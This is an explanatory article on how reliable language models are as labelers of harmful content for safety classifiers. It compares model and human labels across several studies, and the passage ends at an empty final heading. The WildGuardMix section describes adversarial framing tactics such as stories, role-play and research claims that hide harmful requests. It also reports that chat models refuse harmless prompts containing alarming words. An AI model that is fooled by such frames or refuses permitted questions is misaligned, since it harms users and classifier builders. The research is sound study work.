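# How reliable are language models as labelers of harmful content for training safety classifiers?

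## How does a language model label data for a safety classifier?

A safety classifier is a model that marks text as safe or harmful. Social media companies run these classifiers on posts and comments. Chatbot operators run them on conversations, where they are usually called guard models and screen a chat model's input, output, or both. If a guard model marks a user's message as harmful, the system can refuse before the chat model generates anything. If it marks the chat model's answer as harmful, the system can withhold the answer or cut it off.

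Whether a text is harmful depends on the policy, the written rules that say what counts as harm. Qwen (2025), the model team at Alibaba, wrote a policy for its guard model Qwen3Guard with nine categories, including violence, self-harm, personal information and copyright violation. Some of the same texts would count as safe under a policy that left out copyright. Most classifiers learn the rules from many example texts, each with a label that says whether the text is harmful. Qwen3Guard learned from more than 1.19 million examples. A label can come from a person (a human label) or from a large language model that the classifier's builders have prompted to judge the text (a model label). The model that does this is called the labeling model.

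A large model usually labels a training set once, and a small, fast classifier trained on those labels does the daily screening. The large model could also do the screening itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a model that takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. But according to OpenAI's technical report, *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model needs so much time and computing power that it is hard to run over everything on a platform, and a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

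### Why builders use model labels

Of the reasons to label data with a language model, cost is the easiest to measure. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers $416 to label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, or 8.3 cents a comment. GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. This slightly overstates the model's advantage, because 1,200 of the human-labeled comments went to three or six workers each. A single human label cost closer to five cents, which is still roughly fifty times the model's price.

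Labeling speed matters most when the rules change. OpenAI, which sells GPT-4, claims in *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023), an early public description of the method, that the model cuts the time for a round of policy changes from months to hours. The company also claims that the labels are more consistent, since human moderators interpret rules differently and take time to learn new ones.

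Labeling with a model also reduces how much harmful material people have to see. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company and found 24.4% in moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored worse on both distress and secondary trauma than colleagues who saw it less often. A one-off survey cannot prove that the content caused the distress, and half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support thought the move had improved their wellbeing. People who label data for AI training see similar material. The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* gathers press reports on women in small Indian towns who sort violent and sexual content so that models can learn to block it. Model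 labels don't end this exposure, because people still have to label the examples that builders use to check the model.

### From raw text to a trained classifier

The first step is to collect text. Hakimi and colleagues downloaded 467,660 comments from the TikTok accounts of six German parties and kept 277,902 after removing duplicates, emoji-only comments and comments in other languages. A cheaper model, Llama-3.3-70B, then selected the 25,974 related to immigration. To check whether this filter had missed relevant comments, the researchers ran GPT-5.2 on 500 of the comments it discarded, and GPT-5.2 found no mention of immigration in any of them. They acknowledge that a human check would be stronger evidence.

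Developers of guard models often lack suitable text, so they have a language model write it. The Qwen team gave a language model seed examples and keywords for each category of its policy and asked for more examples. It also paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones ("How to make a bomb", "How to make a cake") so that the classifier would not learn to react to the word "make". Harmful answers were harder to get because chat models with safety training rarely write them, so the team used base models, which have not had that training.

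The next step requires the policy and a small set of texts that experts label by hand. In OpenAI's 2023 method, GPT-4 labels the same texts without seeing the experts' labels. The experts review the disagreements, ask the model for its reasoning, rewrite the ambiguous parts of the policy, and run the labeling again until they are satisfied. Because they revise the policy using these texts, good agreement on them is weak evidence of good agreement on new ones.

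The labeling prompt combines the policy, the text and an output format. It can request the verdict through a single question or split it into several. Hakimi and colleagues gave the model the same two yes-or-no questions that their human workers answered. The first was whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and the second was whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

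A program extracts the verdict from the model's reply, so builders ask for a rigid format such as JSON. Some replies don't follow it. In the same project, a second labeling model, Qwen3.5, reached its length limit on 136 comments before producing a valid verdict, and the researchers dropped those comments from the training set. Losing half a percent of the comments is harmless unless the model tends to write its longest replies about the hardest cases.

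Most pipelines also check the labels before training. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 assigns each text a category and writes an explanation, and GPT-4o-mini discards cases where the label and explanation are inconsistent. Other developers, such as Qwen, have several labeling models vote. The smaller classifier then trains on the remaining labels. For the TikTok comments, that classifier was an encoder, a small model that sorts text into classes but does not generate it.

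### DT-Guard

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe one such pipeline in unusual detail in *DT-Guard*. They work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, and DT-Guard is their guard model, released in July 2026. They gathered 1,918,565 samples from existing safety datasets, about half of them prompts and half responses, on subjects ranging from jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to bias and toxic language. The samples already had labels, but the datasets used different categories and standards, so the team had a large model, GLM-5.1, relabel them all.

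GLM-5.1, the labeling model, had to write out its reasoning and then fill in three fields. It first labeled the intent as normal, risky, or attack (for prompts that use jailbreak techniques), then chose one of nine risk categories, and finally gave a verdict of safe, unsafe, or borderline. Liu and colleagues chose this order because the topic of a request is often not enough to judge whether it is safe. A question about how phishing emails work could come from someone who trains office staff or from a fraudster, so the model had to judge intent before giving a verdict.

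The team then compared each new verdict with the label that the sample had brought from its source dataset:

- Where the two matched, the sample went straight into the pool.
- Where they differed, GLM-5.1 labeled the sample three more times. If the three runs unanimously supported a new label, a human expert reviewed the case, kept it if the correction held up and deleted it if not.
- If the three runs split two to one, the sample received the label "borderline".

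After this stage, 1,121,574 samples remained, 58.46% of the original. The team sampled again to get a mix of roughly 55% safe, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline, and ended with 811,897. Qwen found that doubling the share of safe examples in an otherwise balanced training set made its classifier more permissive on doubtful cases. The final classifier has four billion parameters and outputs only the three fields, without the reasoning.

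The check has an effect only where GLM-5.1 and the source dataset disagree. If both make the same mistake, it enters the training data unreviewed. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the two agreed, so the unreviewed share is unknown. The label "borderline" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use, because it means only that one model gave different answers on repeated runs. The word usually describes an item on which careful people disagree when they apply the same policy, and a model can give the same answer to such an item on every run.

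### Prompts, responses and posts

A prompt label records whether a request seeks something harmful, and a response label records whether the reply provides it. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines and offers help with the user's own network, while another starts listing steps. The prompt is harmful in both cases, but only the second response is harmful.

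Researchers compared prompt labels with response labels by sending about 6,000 prompts to seven open models, which produced 41,944 pairs of prompt and response. The source datasets marked 53% of the prompts as malicious, but the labeling model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked only 3.66% of the responses as harmful. The prompt and response labels agreed on just 50.46% of pairs. The mismatch is not specific to Gemini, since two human annotators who labeled 1,050 of the pairs agreed with the prompt labels only 57% and 61% of the time. Part of the mismatch comes from a difference in definitions. For many of these prompts, "malicious" meant a prompt injection, a text that tries to override the system's instructions but need not ask for anything dangerous. Most of the disagreement, though, came from models giving safe answers to prompts labeled malicious. The response label also could not be determined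 from the prompt alone, because of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that many safety datasets nevertheless give a prompt and its response a single label. If the Wi-Fi request and its polite refusal share the label "harmful", a classifier for responses learns that refusals are harmful, and if they share the label "safe", a classifier for prompts learns that break-in requests are fine. Clear instructions do not fully prevent people from mixing up the prompt and the response. Oesterling and colleagues analyzed ratings from 123 people who each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations, and found that some marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.

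A social media post has no prompt or reply, so the labeling model has to judge it as a public statement. These statements are often short, and the median comment in the TikTok collection was 14 words long. The hard part in that collection was telling hostility towards immigrants apart from criticism of immigration policy, a distinction that doesn't arise when judging whether a chatbot gave out dangerous instructions.

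### Scoring labels

To score model labels, researchers need a reference label for each text, the one they treat as correct. Usually it is the majority vote of several people or the verdict of an expert. Take 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 40 are harmful according to the reference labels, a share close to the one in the corpus of Mishra and colleagues. The labeling model marks 100 as harmful and catches 20 of the 40:

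| | Reference: harmful | Reference: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Model label: harmful | 20 | 80 |
| Model label: safe | 20 | 880 |

The 80 safe responses that the model marked as harmful are false positives, and the 20 harmful ones that it marked as safe are false negatives. Precision is the share of the model's "harmful" labels that are correct, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of the harmful responses that the model marked as harmful, here 20 of 40, or 50%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.29, where 1 would be perfect.

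Guard-model papers quote F1 more than any other figure. Qwen reports that the combined votes of its labeling models scored an F1 above 0.9 against a human-labeled validation set, but that the training data still contained annotation noise. F1 also depends on the dataset. Where harmful texts are rarer, a labeler with the same error rates will have lower precision, and so a lower F1, because there are proportionally more safe texts to mislabel as harmful.

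Raw agreement, the share of texts on which two labelers give the same verdict, is 900 out of 1,000 in the example. Ninety percent looks respectable. But a labeler that marked every response as safe would reach 96% and find nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

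The model uses "harmful" 10% of the time and the reference 4% of the time. Both would choose "harmful" by chance on 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004 of the texts and "safe" on 0.90 × 0.96 = 0.864, for a chance agreement of 0.868. Kappa is then (0.900 − 0.868) / (1 − 0.868), or 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The labeler that marks everything as safe gets 0. If half of the texts had been harmful and the 100 errors had been split evenly between false positives and false negatives, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

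The effect is milder in real annotations. The two human annotators in Mishra and colleagues' study agreed on 92.57% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.66, and the kappa for the prompt and response labels across the whole corpus was 0.06. For imbalanced data, Mishra and colleagues prefer variants of kappa that fix chance agreement at one half, which raises the two annotators' kappa to 0.85. In the worked example, such a variant would give 0.80 to a labeler whose harmful labels are wrong four times out of five, so where harm is rare, ordinary kappa, read alongside precision and recall, is the safer measure.

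None of these scores separates random from systematic error, a distinction that *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) draws for labels of every kind. Random error is unpredictable and doesn't skew the labels in a consistent direction. For example, a model may label an ambiguous message "safe" on one run and "harmful" on the next, or a tired annotator may click the wrong button. Systematic error recurs on one kind of text, as when a model marks every message that names a drug as harmful, including those from nurses. Repeated runs, like the three in the DT-Guard pipeline, expose much of the random error but little of the systematic error, because the model will give the same wrong label each time. A classifier trained on those labels learns the mistake as if it were part of the policy.

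## How often do model labels match human labels, and what does a mismatch mean?

Published figures for agreement between model and human labels vary widely, even for the same model. *MME-Safety* (2026), a safety benchmark for multimodal models, reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 between GPT-4o and the majority vote of human annotators on the severity of harm in a sample. On posts about the 2024 US election, GPT-4o reached only 0.34 at recognizing unverified claims. The MME-Safety check was small, with 35 annotators who labeled 20 random samples each, but much of the gap probably comes from the tasks, since people also disagreed with one another about unverified claims.

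### Hate speech

In 2025, Shen and colleagues published HateBench, a collection of human-labeled texts that language models wrote about 34 identity groups, defined by religion, race, gender and similar traits. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026), Becker, Jongen and colleagues rebuilt the collection with newer text generators. The new collection had too many texts to label by hand, so they had GPT-5-mini label them. To see how far they could trust its labels, they also used it to relabel the original collection.

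GPT-5-mini's label matched the human label on 6,772 texts (86.4%) and differed on 1,066. In 748 of these mismatches, it marked a text as hateful that people had marked as non-hateful, and in 270 it did the reverse. It labeled the other 48 texts as refusals, meaning that the generator had declined to answer. Its precision was 0.817 and its recall 0.918. These figures imply that it flagged about 18% of the non-hateful texts and missed about 8% of the hateful ones, and that its kappa with the human labels was about 0.73.

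Nearly half of the texts in HateBench are hateful, which makes precision higher than it would be where hateful posts are rarer. With the same error rates on a platform where 4% of posts are hateful, GPT-5-mini would flag about 208 of every thousand posts, and only 37 of those would be hateful. It also did no better overall than TweetHate, an existing hate speech detector, which had almost the same F1 on the same texts (0.864 against 0.865). TweetHate made fewer false positives but missed more of the hateful texts.

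Becker and colleagues then labeled 900 of their new texts by hand, 100 from each generator. GPT-5-mini matched 788 of those labels, or 87.6%. It again over-flagged about three times as often as it missed hateful text, marking 58 non-hateful texts as hateful and missing 19 hateful ones. Another 33 mismatches would not matter to a safety classifier, because people labeled the text as a refusal and GPT-5-mini labeled it as non-hateful. If refusals and non-hateful texts both count as safe, agreement rises to 91.3%.

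That average hides large differences between generators. GPT-5-mini made no errors on the 200 texts from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, but it labeled none of them as hate speech, so they were easy to label. On the texts from OPT, an older model with 6.7 billion parameters, 36% of its labels differed from the human labels. A dataset with many easy texts will therefore show high agreement even if the labels often differ on the hard ones.

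### Election posts

Agreement drops when the categories are vaguer. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, collected nearly 100,000 posts from X about the 2024 US election and had six models sort them into five categories. For 1,000 of the posts they also paid 34 crowd workers, with three workers on each post, and took the majority vote as the reference label. Workers and models read the same definitions. The kappas for three of the categories were:

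| Category | Two crowd workers | One model and the workers' majority | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.62 |
| Speculation (unverified claims) | 0.21 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.58 |

The models compare well with the workers, but the comparison slightly favors the models. Each model was scored against the majority label of three people, which is more consistent than one person's label, while each worker was scored against one other worker. Raw agreement is much higher than kappa here because two workers gave the same hate speech verdict on 91% of posts, and most of those were posts that neither marked.

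Part of the trouble with labeling hate speech may come from the definition, which covered both incitement against people because of their identity and false statements that damage someone's reputation. Labelers therefore had to decide whether an accusation against a politician was false, often from a post of about 30 words. Workers further to the right also marked more posts as hate speech, though the correlation was small (about 0.14). Only six of the 34 workers called themselves conservative or very conservative, so a different panel might have produced a somewhat different majority.

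The models agreed with one another far more than with the workers. On hate speech, two models typically reached a kappa of 0.62 with each other, while no model got above 0.46 with the workers' majority label. Wang and colleagues take the models' agreement with one another as a sign of reliability, but labelers can also agree because they share a mistake. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that people would agree with a label than agreement between two independent people.

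### Ranking harmful answers

The workshop paper *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether large models can identify the most harmful of several answers. Seventeen pairs of graduate students sent prompts to three small chat models and rated the three answers to each prompt from 0 (not harmful) to 3 (most harmful). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then rated the same answers by the same criteria, for 984 prompts.

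Atil and colleagues could not use kappa because the ratings compare answers with each other. They used rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two rankings are, which does not correct for chance. The models again agreed more with one another (0.70 to 0.79) than with the students (0.53 to 0.60).

The paper concludes that the models' agreement with people is low to moderate and that their ratings are not on a par with human ratings. The second conclusion depends on which people the models are compared with. Two experts, who both co-authored the paper, rated 85 of the prompts. The students' overlap with the experts was 0.66, while the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an overlap of 0.57 with the experts. But Sonnet's overlap with the students on those prompts was 0.67, so it matched the students as closely as the experts did.

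The models also flagged less than the human labelers did, the opposite of the pattern in HateBench. The students found 61% of the answers from one small model harmful, while even Sonnet, which came closest to them, found only 56%. The difference between the two studies may come from the criteria. The students' criteria were much broader than hate speech, including vulgar language and the encouragement of immoral activities, and the models may have applied them more narrowly than the students did. Over-flagging on one dataset does not show that a labeling model will over-flag on another.

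### What a human label is worth

In all of these scores, the human label counts as correct. But people disagree, and their disagreement limits the score that any model can get, a limit called the human ceiling on agreement. If a model always gives the right label and a human annotator is wrong on one text in ten, the model will match that annotator on only 90% of the texts, and each of the annotator's mistakes will count against the model.

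The ceiling can be measured directly with DICES, a 2023 dataset in which every rater judged every conversation. It consists of 350 English conversations in which crowd workers steered a Google chatbot towards sensitive topics. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, compared the ratings of 112 people with those of five models of the time. (Oesterling and colleagues, who used the same conversations, count 123 raters.) Each person answered five questions about the chatbot's response, such as whether it was harmful or spread misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. The average rating of a conversation was the share of raters who found it unsafe.

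Movva and colleagues measured how closely each labeler's ratings tracked this average with the Pearson correlation, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. GPT-4 scored 0.59 when it analyzed the conversation before rating it, the best result for any combination of model and prompt. That was higher than the median rater's 0.51 and the scores of 81% of the individual raters. When GPT-4 gave only a rating, it scored 0.47, below the median rater.

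The average of three random raters did better than GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.72. When Movva and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.95. One rater is therefore a poor guide to what the crowd thinks, but the crowd's average is very stable, so noise in the human ratings cannot explain GPT-4's distance from it.

A textbook formula for the reliability of averages ties these numbers together. If one rater correlates with the average of a large crowd at r, the average of k raters should correlate with it at

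√( k·r² / (1 + (k − 1)·r²) )

With r = 0.51 and k = 3, this gives 0.72, which is what Movva and colleagues measured. To get GPT-4's 0.59, k has to be about 1.5. So on this dataset GPT-4's labels were about as good as those from one and a half crowd workers, and a builder who could afford three workers per conversation would have got better labels from them. The models are now old, and newer ones may well score higher, but the calculation is still useful because it converts a correlation into an equivalent number of workers.

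The correlation of 0.51 means that even a labeler that matched the crowd's average exactly would correlate at only about 0.51 with a typical single rater. A builder with one human label per text, as Hakimi and colleagues had for most of their German TikTok comments, cannot tell such a labeler from a mediocre one from that correlation alone.

The choice of human raters matters as well as their number. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares more than 100 crowd raters with trust-and-safety experts on 350 conversations between people and a chatbot. The two groups' disagreements varied systematically with the structure and content of the conversation, so the paper argues against treating the expert label as the truth by default. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (2025), on hate speech, makes a related objection to kappa, which assumes that each text has one correct label and penalizes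 a disagreement over an ambiguous text as heavily as a clear mistake.

### Clear and ambiguous texts

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether models have more trouble with texts that people disagree about, using 13 models and texts from 14 published political science studies. The labels had nothing to do with harm. They recorded, for example, whether a text was about taxes or contained moral rhetoric. But as in safety labeling, the task was to give a yes-or-no verdict under written rules. The three researchers, all PhD students, each labeled 100 texts per study without discussing them, and the models labeled the same texts from the same instructions.

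Nakamura and colleagues then set aside one person at a time. They counted a text as clear if the other two people agreed on it, and as ambiguous if not. They split the 14 studies into two halves by how well people agreed. In the half with better agreement, the models matched the person set aside on about 89% of the clear texts and 66% of the ambiguous ones. In the other half, the figures were 81% and 65%.

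A match rate of 66% is higher than people achieve on this test. When two people split on a yes-or-no question, the third must side with one of them, so on average each of the two matches the third on half of such texts. The models also disagreed more with one another on texts where people disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". The measure is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. In the first half of the studies it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 on texts where they did not.

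Ambiguity raised the rate of mismatches, but most were on texts that two people had labeled the same way. In the half with better agreement, two people disagreed on about 13 texts in every 100. At the rates above, a model would disagree with the third person on about 4 of those 13 texts and on about 10 of the other 87. Agreement between two people doesn't guarantee that a text is clear, though. The same figures imply that the third person disagreed with the other two on six or seven of the 87 texts, so many of the ten mismatches may be texts on which the model agreed with the other two people.

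Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch is no reason to presume the model is wrong. Their data support this for attentive people and recent models working from the same instructions, but their study design cannot detect mistakes that people and models share. If all of them read a coded insult as innocent, the text counts as clear and they all score well. Such texts matter a great deal in safety work because people who post abuse often try to disguise it.

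The researchers also rewrote the instructions for one study, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and the people and models labeled the texts again. Agreement among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for more than two labelers. Most of the recent models improved too, but two of the smallest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse with the longer instructions. Other people would probably improve less than these three, who had written the new rules and had seen the texts before. Still, the gain shows that the original instructions caused part of the disagreement.

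### Why labelers disagree

A mismatch can thus have several causes, and they call for different remedies. Oesterling and colleagues divide them into three:

- **A misread task.** The labeler judges the wrong thing, such as the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Better training and quality control can fix this.
- **An unclear policy.** The rules do not settle the case. They may not specify, for example, whether a chatbot has done enough if it changes the subject when a user makes a hateful remark. The remedy is to rewrite the rules.
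- **Different values.** People understand the rules in the same way and still disagree about what is harmful. No rewording settles this, and someone has to decide whose view counts.

The last two can be hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing one side's view. A majority vote hides the distinction, since it returns one label whatever caused the split.

Asking labelers to explain each verdict would help, but it is expensive, and neither people nor language models reliably report how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, therefore developed Annotator Policy Models, which infer a labeler's implicit rules from the labels alone. The method has four steps:

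1. **Build a list of concepts.** GPT-4o reads texts from BeaverTails, a public dataset of prompts and chatbot responses with safety labels, and lists the words and phrases relevant to safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group the rest, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This leaves 483 concepts.
2. **Find the concepts in each text.** A program compares the meaning of each text with each concept and keeps about ten concepts per text. It records only that a text mentions a weapon, and makes no judgment about whether the mention is harmful.
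3. **Fit a simple model to one labeler's verdicts.** The model predicts "safe" unless the concepts in the text count against it. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and adds up the weights. The other learns rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions both A and B".
4. **Compare labelers.** Because all the fitted models use the same concepts, the researchers can list those that count for one labeler and not for another.

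To check the method, the researchers created two artificial labelers by telling GPT-4o to treat everything about weapons as safe in one run and everything about drugs as safe in another. The fitted models recovered this difference. In a second check, they had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a fitted model had relied on. In most cases, the original labeler labeled the edited text as the fitted model predicted.

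The paper's abstract claims that its fitted models are more than 80% accurate, but on BeaverTails the weighted version predicted between 73% and 82% of the five labeling models' verdicts on new texts. For one of the five, Qwen3-4B, the learned rules identified only 47% of the texts the model had marked unsafe. A fitted model can suggest where two labelers differ, but it is too crude to explain individual verdicts.

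In the same experiments, the labels also depended on which model assigned them. The five models, two from OpenAI and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, labeled the BeaverTails responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Any two of them disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses, even when both came from the same company. BeaverTails has no detailed labeling guidelines, which probably added to the disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 of the dataset's labels could change if different people relabeled it. This is an extrapolation from models to people, based on earlier findings that people disagree on safety labels more than models do.

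They then fitted a model to each human rater in DICES and compared it with one fitted to the verdicts of safety experts. The comparison identified the raters who had judged the user instead of the chatbot. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a user, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts marked these responses as safe, but the raters' objections were reasonable because the instructions did not cover such cases.

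Safety ratings also differed by demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters were more likely than older ones to mark this as unsafe. Most demographic groups had rules that flagged responses the overall majority had marked as safe, and a classifier trained on the majority labels would have no data on those objections.

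The meaning of a mismatch in DICES therefore depends on why the raters chose their label. If most raters mark a polite reply as unsafe because the user was rude, a model that followed the instructions and marked it safe is scored as wrong even though its label is correct. If most raters mark it as unsafe because they think a chatbot should confront rudeness, the model has applied a different standard, and the builder has to choose between the two standards.

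### Is a typical rater good enough?

Some researchers argue that replacing a human labeler with a model loses nothing if the model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) defend their labels this way in *Chain of Risk*. They had two models score the reasoning and answers of chat models on 20 safety principles. They report that, on 80 samples also scored by three people, the models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

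The argument holds if the model's errors are scattered. Suppose a model labels 1,000 texts, 100 of which mention a particular religion, and gets 50 of the 1,000 wrong. Its agreement is 95% wherever the errors fall. If they fall at random, about five are on the texts that mention the religion, so a classifier trained on the labels gets about 95 correct examples out of 100. If all 50 are on those texts, half of the classifier's training examples about the religion are mislabeled.

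A single model also replaces several raters, whose errors can differ. If three people each make independent errors on 10% of texts, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Running one model several times doesn't reduce errors in this way if they are systematic. Even without a majority vote, several people who divide up a dataset have different blind spots, and each person's blind spot affects only their share of the labels. In the German TikTok project, a blind spot of GPT-5.2 would have affected the whole set of model labels. People's errors are not fully independent either, and a majority vote preserves any blind spot the raters share.

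Movva and colleagues' data show that a model can outperform the typical rater and still make systematic errors. GPT-4 rated 27 conversations as safe that most raters had found unsafe. In 17 of them, the chatbot had given a bland answer to a request for medical, legal, financial or personal advice, and the raters did not want it to give such advice at all. GPT-4 rated another 21 conversations as unsafe that most raters had found safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had repeated a stereotype that the raters found harmless or had stayed neutral towards a hateful remark. GPT-4 was more lenient than the raters about advice and stricter about prejudice. Its score of 0.59 does not show this pattern, and a classifier trained on its labels would let through advice that most of the raters considered unsafe.

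The HateBench labels have a similar problem. GPT-5-mini's F1 was 0.959 on texts about Christians and 0.955 on texts about Mormons, but only 0.754 on texts about Asian people and 0.761 on texts about Black people. Per hateful text caught, it made between seven and eight times as many errors on texts about Asian people as on texts about Christians. The groups averaged about 230 texts each, so a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Becker and colleagues do not report whether the extra errors were mostly false positives or false negatives, and some could be mistakes in the human labels. A builder who saw only the overall agreement of 86.4% would not know about the gap.

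There is less evidence that models agree more with one demographic group of raters than another. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) covers four datasets and reports that the choice of model, the prompt and the amount of disagreement among people all predicted a model's agreement with a rater much better than the rater's demographics did. Movva and colleagues found no significant difference between race and gender groups in how closely GPT-4 matched them, but their data could not have shown a moderate difference. For Latina raters, a correlation between 0.44 and 0.64 would have been consistent with chance. Clustering of mismatches by topic is better documented, and it affects a classifier more directly because the classifier's input is the text and doesn't include who rated it.

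A small validation set cannot rule out frequent errors on harmful outputs or on particular topics. Li and colleagues checked 1,600 scores, but these came from 80 outputs, each scored on 20 principles, and the scores for one output are not independent. Most outputs in their study had low severity scores, so if the 80 resembled the rest, much of the agreement was probably on outputs with nothing wrong in them. A topic that made up 5% of the data would have appeared in about four of the 80.

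## Which borderline requests are mislabeled, and in which direction?

A labeling model's errors can cluster by subject, as GPT-5-mini's did on texts about Asian and Black people, or by wording. For example, a question about a tennis shot can sound violent, and a request for dangerous instructions can sound like homework. In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) set out to train a guard model to judge both kinds of request correctly. Language models wrote and labeled most of the 92,000 examples in their dataset, WildGuardMix, and other researchers have since checked some of the labels by hand.

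### Kinds of borderline request

Some harmless questions contain alarming words, such as "How do I smash a ball in tennis?" or a programmer's question about how to kill, or stop, a Python process. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write such questions using ten patterns from XSTest, which tests whether chat models refuse too readily. Besides words with two meanings, the patterns include historical events and the private details of fictional characters, such as Captain Ahab's social security number. Chat models refused these harmless prompts so often that, to collect answers, the researchers had to append a sentence saying the request was not harmful. Labeling models have usually had the same kind of safety training, so their most likely error on these questions is a false positive, marking a harmless question as harmful.

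Other prompts put a harmful goal inside a harmless frame, such as a story, a role-play or a claim to be doing research. WildGuardMix calls these prompts adversarial. To make them, the researchers collected framing tactics from real conversations and used two to seven at a time to rewrite direct requests. They also rewrote harmless requests this way, so that a classifier could not treat the frame as proof of harm. One harmless prompt asks for video game aiming tips through a story about a sharpshooter in a dystopian future. A labeling model that treats every frame as evidence of a harmless goal will mark harmful prompts as safe, while one that treats every frame as evidence of harm will mark the request for aiming tips as harmful.

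A dual-use request, like the question about how phishing emails work, is an undisguised request for information that can protect people or hurt them. If the policy does not determine its label, neither "harmful" nor "harmless" is an error.

Responses can be borderline too, most often when a chat model refuses a request and then partly fulfills it.

### The AIMS study

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel the prompts in WildGuardMix that were hardest to classify. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English prompts, used them to predict the probability that each remaining prompt was harmful, and selected the prompts with an average prediction between 0.35 and 0.65. Of these, 70.1% were adversarial.

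Six university students who had taken courses in language processing then labeled the selected prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt they wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to obtain and chose one of four labels: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful. The median time per label was 57 seconds. The annotators could discard a prompt as nonsensical or too ambiguous to judge, and the researchers removed 222 of the 1,946 annotations, mostly for this reason. The remaining 1,724 annotations cover 1,275 prompts and form a dataset called AIMS.

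After merging the four labels into safe and harmful, Ferrao and colleagues found that 27.5% of the prompts had changed label. The annotators marked 15.2% of all prompts as harmful where WildGuardMix had marked them safe, and 12.3% as safe where it had marked them harmful. Because these changes nearly cancel out, the share of harmful labels rose by about three percentage points, so comparing only that share before and after would reveal very little of the relabeling.

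Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of adversarial prompts, which use a deceptive frame, and 7.0% of direct ones. According to the paper, the difference arises because deceptive frames hide harmful intent from automated labelers more than from people. That is plausible, but the frames may also have made the annotators too suspicious. WildGuardMix contains thousands of harmless requests with the same kinds of frames, and an annotator who has just seen several real attempts at deception may mark one as harmful.

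By one estimate, about three in five of the label changes corrected an error, and the rest replaced a correct label with a wrong one. The estimate assumes that every prompt has one correct label and that all labelers make independent errors. On the 225 prompts that more than one person labeled, the annotators' kappa was 0.55. If about half of the prompts are harmful, two annotators disagreed on about 22% of them, not far below the 27.5% on which an annotator differed from the original label. Under the estimate's assumptions, these two rates imply that an annotator was wrong on about 13% of the prompts and the original label on about 20%. The estimate is weakest for dual-use prompts, which may have no single correct label.

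Most of the labels also come from only one annotator each. The researchers divided the range from 0.35 to 0.65 into six equal slices and gave each annotator one slice, so a strict annotator would have skewed the labels for a whole slice towards harmful.

The 27.5% applies only to prompts that Ferrao and colleagues selected because classifiers trained on the original labels were unsure about them, so it is not an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole. When Rao and colleagues had people check a sample of 500 items, GPT-4's prompt labels matched the human majority on 92%. The selection could also have missed some of the worst errors. If the original labels are consistently wrong about one type of disguise, the classifiers will score such prompts confidently, outside the range used for selection.

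### Training on the new labels

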